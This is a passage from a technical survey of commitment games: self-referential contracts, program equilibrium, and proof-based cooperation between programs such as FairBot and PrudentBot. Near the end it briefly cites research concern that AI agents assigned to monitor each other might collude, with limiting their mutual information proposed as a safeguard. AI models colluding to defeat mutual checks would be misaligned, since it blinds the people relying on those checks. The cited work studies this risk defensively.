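| For all offers of an item at a price, if the customer pays that price under that offer, the merchant delivers the item | To honor its own offers |

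A merchant would normally intend only the last version. It also lets the merchant deliver before the customer pays, because the delivery refers to the offer, not the payment.

Cupid can also express deadlines. In one example, the merchant promises to ship within five days of payment if the customer orders and pays at least 90% of the quoted amount within ten days of the quote. Cupid translates this commitment into database queries that list the instances in each state. The query for violations finds every quote with an order and a timely payment but no shipment within the five days. A second commitment can promise a refund of 110% for each violation.

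One commitment can refer to another in this language. For example, a merchant can promise to ship if the customer makes a particular commitment to pay within two days of the quote. But the parties must define the customer's commitment beforehand. A contract that responds to whatever commitment the other party writes needs a different method.

### How a contract can refer to itself

Peters and Szentes give the example of Pennsylvania's reciprocal tax exemption, which shows the difficulty. If another state exempted Pennsylvanians unconditionally, Pennsylvania would have no reason to exempt that state's residents in return. A reciprocal law must therefore exempt the residents of any state that has a reciprocal law, so its definition is circular. Written out in full, the law would exempt residents of any state that exempts residents of any state that exempts residents of any state, and so on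 forever.

Their solution uses the contracts' Gödel codes, which identify texts by number much as computers store texts as strings of digits. The function that turns the other players' codes into an action must be definable, meaning that some formula of first-order arithmetic is true of exactly the right combinations of inputs and output. For example, let 0 stand for C and 1 for D, and consider this formula:

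(*y* = 0 or *y* = 1) and there is a *z* such that 2*z* = *x* + *y*.

If *x* is the code of the other player's contract and *y* is the action, this contract makes its owner cooperate when the code is even and defect when it is odd.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player would rather cooperate exactly when the other contract has the same code as its own. It can't simply write its contract's code into the text, because changing the number changes the text and therefore the code. Peters and Szentes avoid this in four steps:

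1. Write a text with a blank, *x*: "Decode *x* into a text, write *x* into that text's blank, and find the code of the result. Play C if the other contract has this code, and D otherwise."
2. Find the code of this unfinished text, and call it *g*.
3. Write *g* into the blank. The text is now a complete contract.
4. Check what it requires. Decoding *g* gives the unfinished text from step 1, and writing *g* into its blank gives the complete contract. The player therefore cooperates exactly when the other contract has the code of this one.

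The complete contract contains the code *g* of the unfinished version and instructions for completing that version, but not its own code. Kurt Gödel used the same technique to construct arithmetical sentences that refer to themselves.

Two copies of this contract are an equilibrium for the same reason as two copies of Tennenholtz's program.

Players with different roles need contracts that refer to each other. *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems* (Szentes, 2015) gives an example with two firms and one consumer. The consumer values one firm's product at 9 and the other's at 8.5, and only the consumer knows which is which. Production costs nothing, and prices are whole numbers from 0 to 10. If the firms set prices independently, their joint profit is at most 2.

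With contracts, each firm can promise to charge 9 if the consumer reports preferring its product and 10 if not. Each firm also promises to charge nothing if the other firm has submitted any contract except the expected one. The consumer then pays 9 for the preferred product, which is its full value. To write these contracts, the firms start with two texts that each have two blanks, find the code of each unfinished text, and fill the blanks in each text with the two codes. Szentes concludes that the law should prohibit such contracts in markets where each customer deals with only one seller.

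### Why the outcome is always definite

Contracts that respond to other contracts' codes avoid the circularity of matching promises, because a contract's code is fixed once the contract is written. To find what any set of contracts requires, the players insert each contract's code into the others and read the results. Peters and Szentes note that this works even if the other player submits nonsense, because nonsense also has a code.

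An arithmetical formula is always either true or false of given numbers, whereas a program may run forever without producing an action. Peters and Szentes prefer to enlarge the language rather than allow only programs that always halt, a restriction they consider arbitrary.

A definite answer may still be impossible to find, because no algorithm can decide every arithmetical statement. A court could therefore face a valid contract whose terms it had no general method of working out. This problem doesn't affect the contracts in the tax and pricing examples, which only compare codes. Peters and Szentes note that a Turing machine can compute all the equilibrium contracts they construct for complete information, so requiring contracts to be computable would rule out none of them.

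### Above and below what programs can do

"First-order" describes two languages of very different power. Cupid's queries run over a finite database, so they always finish. Standard queries of this kind are weaker than a program with a loop and can't, for example, trace a delivery through a chain of subcontractors of unknown length.

First-order arithmetic can go beyond what programs compute because its statements can cover infinitely many numbers. Suppose one player submits a program and the other a first-order contract. The contract can require cooperation if the program gives the same output as some model program on every possible input, which no program can check in every case.

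Peters and Szentes make the stronger claim that a contract can test whether another *first-order contract* describes the same function as a given one. This cannot hold for every contract in the language. For any arithmetical sentence *S*, there is a contract that acts like the given one if *S* is true and does the opposite if *S* is false. The two contracts describe the same function exactly when *S* is true, so the test would separate the true sentences of arithmetic from the false ones. Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula can do that. A first-order contract can compare the behavior of programs, but not of all contracts in its own language.

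### What the contracts can reach

In Peters and Szentes's model, a contract may leave its owner several actions to choose from. The players submit contracts simultaneously, and then each chooses an action from those its contract allows. For any finite game with complete information and any number of players, they prove that a combination of definite actions *a*\* can be an equilibrium outcome if and only if every player *i* has

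*u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*\*) ≥ min<sub>*a*<sub>−*i*</sub></sub> max<sub>*a*<sub>*i*</sub></sub> *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*<sub>*i*</sub>, *a*<sub>−*i*</sub>),

where *a*<sub>−*i*</sub> stands for the other players' actions. The right-hand side is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold player *i* with definite actions when player *i* makes its best reply.

The equilibrium contracts extend the self-referring one. Each player plays its part of *a*\* if everyone has submitted the expected contract. If exactly one player has not, the others take the actions that hold that player to its minimum. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a player less than its minimum, because the player can always submit a contract that leaves all its actions open and then make its best reply.

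Since this version allows only definite actions, the minimum can be higher than the security level. In Matching Pennies, a player who makes its best reply to a definite choice always wins 1. The minimum is therefore 1 for both players, but one player's gain is the other's loss, so no definite outcome gives both of them that much. Peters and Szentes extend Kalai and colleagues' construction to any number of players for the case where players can choose their contracts at random. The players can then support every correlated strategy that has rational probabilities and gives each player at least a minimum adjusted for randomization. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, so they can support the uneven target (4, 1.5).

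Peters and Szentes use another self-referring contract to prove that contracts in their language can't enforce harsher punishments by reacting differently to each deviation. Propositional promises can, which is why they leave one player certain to lose in Matching Pennies.

Suppose player 1's contract shows heads or tails depending on player 2's contract. Then player 2 can trigger at least one of these reactions while showing whichever side it likes. If not, there would be a side *f*(heads) that player 2 could never show while player 1 showed heads, and a side *f*(tails) that it could never show while player 1 showed tails. But player 2 could submit this contract: "Work out how player 1's contract reacts to this contract. If it shows heads, show *f*(heads). If it shows tails, show *f*(tails)." This would produce one of the supposedly impossible combinations, which is a contradiction. Player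 2 can therefore always arrange a mismatch and win.

As Szentes puts it, punishments can depend on who deviates but not on the deviator's contract. The expressive language protects the deviating player here, because that player can use all of it too. Fixing a broad language in advance, instead of tailoring one to the desired outcome, also allows Peters and Szentes to prove that some outcomes cannot be achieved, which they need for games with private information.

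### When players know different things

A player's private information, such as its costs or how much it values a product, is called its type. Game theorists usually assume that all players know the probability of each type, but that each player knows only its own actual type. A player can submit a different contract for each of its types, so other players' contracts can depend on its type by depending on its contract.

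This creates a problem that a central mechanism designer does not have. Such a designer asks the players for their types and then tells them what to do. Peters and Szentes give an example in which player 1 has one of two equally likely types and player 2 has no private information:

| | Type 1: left | Type 1: right | Type 2: left | Type 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 | 2, −1 | 0, 4 |
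| **Player 1: bottom** | 0, 4 | 2, −1 | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Without any commitment, both players choose at random with equal odds. Player 1 gets 1 on average and player 2 gets 2.5. A designer can get each of them 3 by requiring top and left for type 1, and bottom and right for type 2. Player 1 has no reason to lie, because lying would get it 2 instead of 3. Player 2 agrees to take part because refusing would leave it with 2.5.

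Contracts cannot achieve this. Player 2 has to choose left for type 1 and right for type 2, and can learn the type only from player 1's contract, so the two types must submit different contracts. But player 2 can then submit a contract that leaves both actions open, learn the type, and choose the better action. If type 1 responds by playing top with probability π, player 2 gets 4 − π from left and 5π − 1 from right. The best punishment is π = 5/6, which makes both equal to 19/6, or about 3.17. That is still more than 3, so player 2 deviates. The same holds for type 2.

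Contracts do work in a similar game where player 1 has an action that limits player 2's payoff to 0 even when player 2 knows player 1's type. Player 1's two types submit contracts with different codes. Player 2's contract prescribes left for one code and right for the other, and both players get 3.

Peters and Szentes prove that an outcome is an equilibrium exactly when two conditions hold for some set of contracts and punishments. First, no type gains by submitting the contract meant for another type of the same player. Second, no type gains by submitting a contract meant for none of that player's types, even one that uses what the other contracts reveal. The second condition is harder to meet than its counterpart in mechanism design, where players decide whether to take part before they learn anything about each other. Szentes restates the result using a central mechanism in which all messages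 are public and anyone who refuses to take part can still react to them.

The disadvantage disappears if the players' types are independent and each player's payoff depends only on its own type, as in standard auction models. Deviating players gain nothing from what they learn, because the others can use a punishment that is equally severe whatever their types are, so contracts can do everything a central designer can. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* covers a related class of games with independent types. In these games, commitments in a one-shot game can achieve every equilibrium payoff of the infinitely repeated version, and they can still work in some games where the repeated version has no equilibrium.

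### Disclosing information on conditions

Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, finds a larger set of equilibrium payoffs, although her players cannot prove their types to each other. A payoff must be feasible, and it must meet two conditions:

- It is interim individually rational. The other players have a punishment that leaves every type of a deviating player with no more than the agreement gives it, when the deviating player does not know their types.
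- It is incentive compatible. No type gains if the others treat it as a different type.

The outcome that gives both players 3 meets these conditions. If player 2 deviates without learning player 1's type, player 1 can hold player 2 to 2.5 by choosing at random with equal odds. Celik and Peters (2014), in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, explain that Forges restricts the contracts available to the players to avoid an infinite regress, whereas Peters and Szentes allow every conditional contract that can be written as a finite text. The two approaches differ in which outcomes they can support because of what a deviating player learns, so a larger contract language can support fewer outcomes.

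Incentive compatibility still excludes some efficient agreements. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war over a territory worth 1. Country 1 proposes a split, and country 2 either accepts or fights. Suppose country 2 is equally likely to be weak, with a 40% chance of winning, or strong, with a 70% chance, and that war costs each side 0.1. A weak country 2 accepts any share of at least 0.3, and a strong one accepts only 0.6 or more. If country 1 offers 0.3, it gets 0.7 from the weak type and 0.2 from fighting the strong type, or 0.45 on average. If it offers 0.6, both types accept and it gets 0.4. Country 1 therefore offers 0.3, and the two countries go to war whenever country 2 is strong.

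A strong country 2 could let inspectors in to prove its strength. But they would also discover a weak point in its defenses, which country 1 would then attack. The strong country would still get at most 0.6 from the split and would also suffer the attack, so it keeps the inspectors out.

DiGiovanni and Clifton let players make disclosure conditional. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to offering a share equal to country 2's chance of winning and to leaving the weak point alone. There is no war, and a strong country 2 now gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, a weak one gets 0.4 instead of 0.3, and country 1 still averages 0.45. Forges's theorem excludes this agreement because a weak country 2 would rather pretend to be strong. Here it can't pretend, because country 1 offers the larger share only after seeing proof.

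Under these rules, the equilibrium payoffs are all those that are feasible and interim individually rational, whether or not they are incentive compatible. They include every efficient payoff that meets this minimum. This matters in problems such as bargaining between a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation, where efficiency and incentive compatibility can conflict. The result depends on several assumptions:

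- Players can prove their type, and cannot prove a false one.
- Each player can at least choose between disclosing its exact type and disclosing nothing, separately for each of the others.
- Disclosure and actions can both depend on the other players' commitment devices.
- The players share a trustworthy random signal.

When a player deviates, the others disclose their types to each other but not to the deviator, which lets them coordinate the punishment. The contracts of Peters and Szentes lack this protection because anything they reveal is visible to everyone.

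Conditions on disclosure are not always necessary. If country 2 had no weak point, or could hide it while proving its strength, a strong country 2 would disclose its strength voluntarily, and country 1 would take silence as a sign of weakness. But an earlier version of the paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, includes an auction in which voluntary disclosure fails even though there is no weak point to protect. Two firms bid for a good, and both pay their bids, win or lose. In one equilibrium, neither discloses its valuation, and a firm that values the good at *s* gets *s*²/2 on average. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the higher valuation could win with a tiny bid while the other bids nothing, so each firm would get nearly *s*² on average.

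Carrying this out with software is harder, because an agent that shares its source code may also reveal the private information stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information in a separate module. Alternatively, the agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the agreed devices allow. DiGiovanni and Clifton also replace devices that recognize only their exact partners with programs that check whether the others disclose and cooperate. These programs sometimes cooperate without completing the check, which a deviating player can exploit. If the chance of this is set at 1%, a player can gain at most about 2% of the game's highest payoff by deviating.

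All these results assume that players can bind themselves to punish. Celik and Peters study contracts that bind only if everyone agrees; otherwise, each player acts in its own interest. They compare these contracts with a central designer who also cannot punish anyone for refusing to take part. The contracts can achieve more outcomes than the designer can, because a player can use its contract to reveal information that makes refusal less attractive to the others.

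In their example, two competing firms consider forming a cartel. Suppose each firm is equally likely to have low or high costs. If the firms compete while firm 2's costs are secret, a low-cost firm 1 earns 196. If they compete after firm 2's contract has revealed its costs, firm 1 earns 256 when those costs are high and about 128 when they are low, an average of 192. Revealing firm 2's costs therefore makes firm 1 willing to accept a slightly worse cartel agreement.

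## Turing-complete programs that read each other

Working out what a first-order contract requires can be impossible. A machine can find out what a program does just by running it, although the program may never finish. Programs can also run or analyze each other, so players can cooperate without submitting identical source code.

### The program game

In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other players' source code and outputs an action, possibly chosen at random. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

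Tennenholtz builds on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Game theorists had applied similar ideas to the Prisoner's Dilemma in the 1980s. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) recounts that Ken Binmore considered players who exchange their Gödel codes before a game, but regarded cooperation as irrational. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each presented a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot. Tennenholtz arrived at it in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium".

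CliqueBot needs its own text to compare with the other program's. Tennenholtz's programs receive their text as an input, while McAfee's and Howard's reconstruct it with the same fill-in-the-blank technique that Peters and Szentes's contracts use.

Two CliqueBots sustain (3, 3), but only if the players agree on the exact text in advance. Looser tests of the text can be exploited. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), on program equilibrium, Caspar Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which some programs looked for particular words in the opponent's text. As he remembers it, the winning program contained those words but defected anyway.

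### What comparing texts can reach

Tennenholtz's folk theorem states that a program equilibrium can yield a given payoff for each player if and only if two conditions hold:

- the players could get these payoffs in the base game by randomizing separately;
- each player gets at least its security level.

In the equilibrium, each program checks whether the other program's text is the expected one. If it is, the program plays its part of the target. If not, it plays the mixed strategy that holds the other player to its security level. A player can always secure this level with a program that ignores its input and plays the player's maximin mixed strategy.

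Such programs can reach the uneven target (4, 1.5) without sealed envelopes. If the texts are as expected, player 2's program cooperates and player 1's cooperates with probability ½. Player 1 can't misreport the coin toss because its program tosses the coin, and changing the odds would change the program's text.

In general, if player 1's program cooperates with probability *x* and player 2's with probability *y*, the average payoffs are

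*u*₁ = 1 − *x* + 4*y* − *xy* and *u*₂ = 1 − *y* + 4*x* − *xy*.

As *x* and *y* vary from 0 to 1, these payoffs cover the feasible quadrilateral, so separate randomization excludes no targets in the running example. It does exclude some targets in other games, such as a payoff of 5 each in the game where two players choose to fight or relinquish. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) notes that Kalai and colleagues' technique covers these targets too if the players choose their programs at random.

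Players who choose at random among Tennenholtz's loop-free programs can already reach every payoff that the commitment folk theorem allows. With complete information, Turing-complete programs therefore add no new payoffs, as long as players can still randomize in private to protect their security levels.

Fortnow drops that protection and allows any program, but multiplies a player's payoff by δ<sup>*t*</sup> if its program takes *t* steps, where δ is slightly less than 1. A program that never halts earns its owner nothing. If the opponent's program text differs from what was expected, the equilibrium programs run it to find its action, then choose the reply that gives the opponent the lowest payoff. Programs cannot randomize while they run, so a deviating player cannot hide its action.

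Suppose the winner of Matching Pennies gets 2 and the loser gets 0. In the base game, a player can guarantee an average of 1 by tossing a coin. In Fortnow's program game, a player who deviates from an agreement always loses, so an agreement that gives one player about 1.8 and the other about 0.2 can be an equilibrium. This is possible because the programs cannot toss coins, not because they can express a richer set of conditions.

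Fortnow also finds an equilibrium in a game with infinitely many actions that has no Nash equilibrium. Two players each name a whole number, and the higher number wins 100, or they get 50 each if they tie. No strategy is stable, because the other player can always name a larger number. Fortnow's programs name 1 if the texts are as expected, and otherwise run the opponent's program and name a number 1 higher than its output. In equilibrium both programs name 1, and each player gets just under 50.

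For ordinary finite games, the advantage of a richer language is that programs can respond to each other's behavior, mainly through simulation or proof.

### Running the other player's program

A program could simply run the opponent's program and copy its action, but two such programs would call each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a small chance of stopping. His program, known as the ε-grounded FairBot, works as follows:

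1. With probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program with this program as its input, and do what it does.

If both players submit this program, each run either cooperates at once or starts another run and copies its action. The chain of runs ends with probability 1, and the last run cooperates, so both players cooperate.

Let *N* be the average number of runs in a chain, counting the first. The first run always takes place, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain of the same average length. Therefore

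*N* = 1 + (1 − ε)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/ε.

With ε at 0.01, each player's program starts a chain of 100 runs on average. A larger ε saves computation but weakens the punishment for defecting.

Suppose player 2 submits Oesterheld's program and player 1 submits one that cooperates with it with probability *p*. Player 2's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. Substituting this for *y* in the formula for *u*₁ gives player 1 an average payoff of

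1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*p* − (1 − ε)*p*².

Always cooperating yields 3 and always defecting yields 1 + 4ε, so player 1 gains nothing by always defecting instead of always cooperating if ε is at most ½. But if ε is above ⅓, the payoff peaks before *p* reaches 1, so player 1 can do better by defecting occasionally. With ε at 0.4, for example, always defecting yields 2.6 and always cooperating yields 3, but cooperating five times in six yields about 3.02.

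In the running example, then, two of these programs form an equilibrium if ε is at most ⅓, and three runs per player are enough on average. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), defecting against a cooperator gives a payoff of only 4, so ε can be as high as ⅔.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, since both "start" by cooperating and then copy the opponent's last action. The comparison is exact here, because setting the discount factor δ to 1 − ε turns the limit of ⅓ on ε into the condition δ ≥ ⅔ that tit-for-tat needs in the repeated game. The rounds take place inside the programs, so the players need to play the game only once.

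The program does slightly worse against an unconditional defector, averaging 1 − ε instead of 1, but it only needs to run the other program. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this works even if the other program is a large neural network, which it may be impossible to prove anything about.

### More players, and the limits of simulation

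With three players, a program that simulates both of the others starts two runs, each of which may start two more. If each run has a 0.1 probability of stopping without simulating anyone, the process has a 1 in 9 chance of ever finishing.

Simulating one other player chosen at random works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting punishes everybody. It fails when the punisher needs to know who defected first. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can transfer 3 from one of them to the other. A player who defects gains 5. Player 1's transfer and the remaining player's defection each take 3 from the defector, so both are needed to deter it. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or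 was punishing player 3.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it runs every program, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence. The simulated programs play the earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game and cannot detect that they are being simulated. The original program then responds to the whole history of those rounds, including who defected first.

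The number of runs multiplies at each level, so for small ε the average running time is infinite. But most runs are duplicates, and storing their results makes the average finite. With this method, simulation can support every feasible payoff strictly above the security levels, for any number of players. This includes payoffs that require the players to correlate their actions.

Without shared random numbers, programs that simulate each other can reach fewer outcomes than programs that compare each other's text. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone takes 14 and leaves the others nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.

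Suppose pirate 1's program defects three-quarters of the time. The others simulate it with their own random numbers, so each simulation shows a defection with probability ¾, independently of the other simulation and of what pirate 1 actually does. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10¾. Responding by defecting would still leave pirate 1 with more than 10. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation-based programs cannot sustain full cooperation in this game without shared randomness, provided the programs don't punish by refusing to halt. Programs that compare text can sustain it, because every other program will always detect a changed text.

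Even in a two-player game, simulating the other program once may not prevent cheating. In a trust game, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 then either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4. If player 2's program keeps everything with probability *q*, player 2 averages 2 + 2*q* − 4*q*² dollars, which rises from $2 when *q* is 0 to $2.25 when *q* is ¼. Cooper and colleagues propose that player 1 simulate twice and send the money only if both runs return $4. Player 2's average is then 2 − 6*q*² + 4*q*³ dollars, which is highest when player 2 always returns the money.

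They also prove a folk theorem without shared randomness for games in which each player's payoff is the sum of separate effects of each player's action. The theorem covers the example with transfers, where their programs sustain cooperation if ε is below 1/6. For other games, it is not known exactly which payoffs simulation can support without shared randomness.

### Proving that the other player cooperates

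A program can also look for a mathematical proof of what the opponent will do. FairBot, from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and it can describe programs encoded as numbers.

If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. An opponent therefore gets 3 if FairBot finds a proof, and at most 1 if it doesn't. Two FairBots are an equilibrium if they cooperate with each other, but it is not obvious that they do, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists face this question without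 hints, and that all of them got it wrong at first.

The two programs cooperate because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any statement φ. If Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it also proves φ itself. Let *A* stand for "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and *B* for "the second cooperates with the first". The argument, which Vladimir Slepnev first gave in an unpublished draft, runs as follows:

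1. By the definition of FairBot, Peano arithmetic proves "if *A* is provable, then *B*" and "if *B* is provable, then *A*".
2. It therefore proves "if *A* and *B* are both provable, then *A* and *B*".
3. A proof of the combined statement "*A* and *B*" gives a proof of each part.
4. Peano arithmetic therefore proves "if '*A* and *B*' is provable, then *A* and *B*".
5. By Löb's theorem, it proves "*A* and *B*".
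6. Each FairBot's search succeeds, so both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem relies on self-reference. Gödel's technique produces a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". If ψ is provable, then so is this equivalent sentence, and so is the statement that ψ is provable. Together these two give a proof of φ. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if ψ is provable, then φ is provable". The theorem assumes that Peano arithmetic also proves "if φ is provable, then φ", so it proves "if ψ is provable, then φ". That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so Peano arithmetic proves ψ. It can then prove that ψ is provable, and φ follows.

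*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that if φ is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If a system like Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction.

FairBot resembles the propositional promise to match the other player, which allowed both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Requiring a *proof* of cooperation rules out mutual defection. But the default matters too. If a program instead cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects, then by the same argument two copies of it prove that they both defect, and so they do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled an open question about how this program plays against FairBot when both can search only for proofs of limited length. Its results were checked with the proof assistant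 Lean.

### Rewarding only conditional cooperators

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PrudentBot's second proof may also use the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without this assumption, PrudentBot could not prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates.

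The following table shows what the program in each row earns against the program in each column.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three against every opponent in the table. Barasz and colleagues defend its defection against CooperateBot with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold who goes out and infects others is playing a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return.

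PrudentBot needs to check how its opponent treats DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program in their framework checks only how the opponent treats the program itself, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with such a program, so it cannot tell them apart. A promise that rewards only conditional cooperators therefore has to refer to how the opponent would treat somebody else.

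No program does best against every opponent, since someone can always write an opponent that punishes it. Barasz and colleagues' TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot gets a payoff of 1 against TrollBot, while CooperateBot gets 3.

### A language in which outcomes are decidable

No algorithm can predict the behavior of every program, but FairBot and PrudentBot are written in a restricted language where prediction is always possible. Barasz and colleagues call programs in this language modal agents. A modal agent's rule uses "and", "or", "not" and "if" to combine statements about how the opponent acts against that agent and against simpler modal agents. Every statement must appear inside the operator □, which means "it is provable that". FairBot's rule is □(the opponent cooperates with FairBot).

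These rules are formulas of provability logic, so an algorithm can evaluate them level by level. □φ is true at a level if φ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every statement counts as provable there. The claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that it does not prove a contradiction, is therefore false at level 0 and true at every higher level. The table shows the resulting action of the first program in each pair.

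| Encounter | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

In the second row, FairBot cooperates at level 0 because everything counts as provable. DefectBot defects at level 0, so from level 1 on its cooperation is not provable and FairBot defects. Each program's action always stops changing at some level, and that is the action the program takes. Barasz and colleagues also checked their results with a computer program that computes the outcomes of these encounters.

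Any two modal agents that play each other have exactly one outcome, whereas a pair of propositional guards may have several or none. Modal agents also treat two programs alike if Peano arithmetic proves that they behave alike. CliqueBot doesn't do this, so it is not a modal agent. The restrictions that make modal agents predictable also limit which programs they can cooperate with. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of slower FairBots that rely on increasingly strong consistency assumptions. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with the slowest of them.

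### Searches that have to end

No program can implement FairBot as defined so far, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof. Critch's version, FairBot<sub>*k*</sub>, considers only proofs of fewer than *k* characters and defects if it finds none. It always halts, but Löb's theorem in its usual form no longer applies, because a proof that the two programs cooperate might be too long for either to find.

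Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, and suppose the proof system proves that, for every *k*, *p*(*k*) is true whenever it has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters. If *f* grows fast enough, the system then proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. Two copies of FairBot<sub>*k*</sub> therefore cooperate once *k* is large enough. The proof only has to include the number *k*, which takes about a hundred digits to write even when *k* is 10<sup>100</sup>. It doesn't have to retrace a search through all the shorter proofs.

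The programs need not have the same code or limit. Critch's theorem covers any two programs that each cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will cooperate, as long as both limits are large enough and grow fast enough with the length of the opponent's program. The search can be extremely slow, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Barasz and colleagues therefore present their results as showing that such cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

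### When players use different methods

Players who write their programs separately may choose different methods, but Oesterheld proves that simulation and proof are compatible. Suppose FairBot meets an ε-grounded FairBot. If FairBot can prove that the other program cooperates, FairBot cooperates. Then the other program cooperates too, whether it cooperates immediately or copies FairBot. It is therefore provable that the other program cooperates if its cooperation is provable. By Löb's theorem, its cooperation is provable, so both programs cooperate.

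An ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot must be changed slightly to accept a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, where θ ≤ 1 − ε. CliqueBot defects against all these programs, and they defect against it, except that an ε-grounded FairBot still cooperates with probability ε.

Oesterheld's result also covers a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". As a propositional guard, this condition had no coherent outcome against DefectBot, which always defects, but it has one when the program must prove it. Because DefectBot never cooperates, the condition amounts to "I do not cooperate". The program cooperates exactly when it can prove the condition, so the condition is equivalent to "this condition is not provable". Gödel showed that such a sentence is true but unprovable if the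 system is consistent, so the program finds no proof and defects.

Nash equilibrium does not distinguish this kind of robust cooperation from two matching CliqueBots, since both are equilibria with payoffs of (3, 3). Oesterheld said on AXRP that this literature treats robustness intuitively and has no formal definition of it, which a game theorist had found strange. It is also unclear how tolerant a robust program should be, for example towards an opponent that cooperates only 95% of the time.

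All these programs need the opponent's full program, either to read it or to run it. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only partial information, in the form of probabilities for which program the opponent has submitted. Full information gives the usual program game, and no information gives the base game. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more information allowed equilibria to sustain more cooperation. It also made cooperation more common in an evolutionary model where successful programs spread. They are concerned that AI agents assigned to check each other might collude, in which case limiting what the agents can learn about each other would be a safeguard.

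## Designing the commitment: computing, learning or drafting it

Even if a language can express a good commitment, somebody still has to find it. A designer who knows the payoffs can often calculate the best commitment. Agents that don't know the payoffs can learn commitments through repeated trials, and language models can draft programs and contracts directly.

### Calculating the best commitment

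Most results on how long this calculation takes concern a leader who commits first and one or more followers who see the commitment and respond. Sauerberg and Oesterheld credit Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm with the first study of the problem. In this field, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the payoff table. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithm.

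The leader's best commitment is easy to compute when there is only one follower. A leader who commits to a definite action can work out the follower's best reply to each action and compare the results. A leader who can randomize has infinitely many mixtures to consider, but Conitzer and Sandholm's method needs only one linear program for each of the follower's actions. Each program finds the leader's best mixture among those to which the follower's action is a best reply. The leader then picks the best of these solutions.

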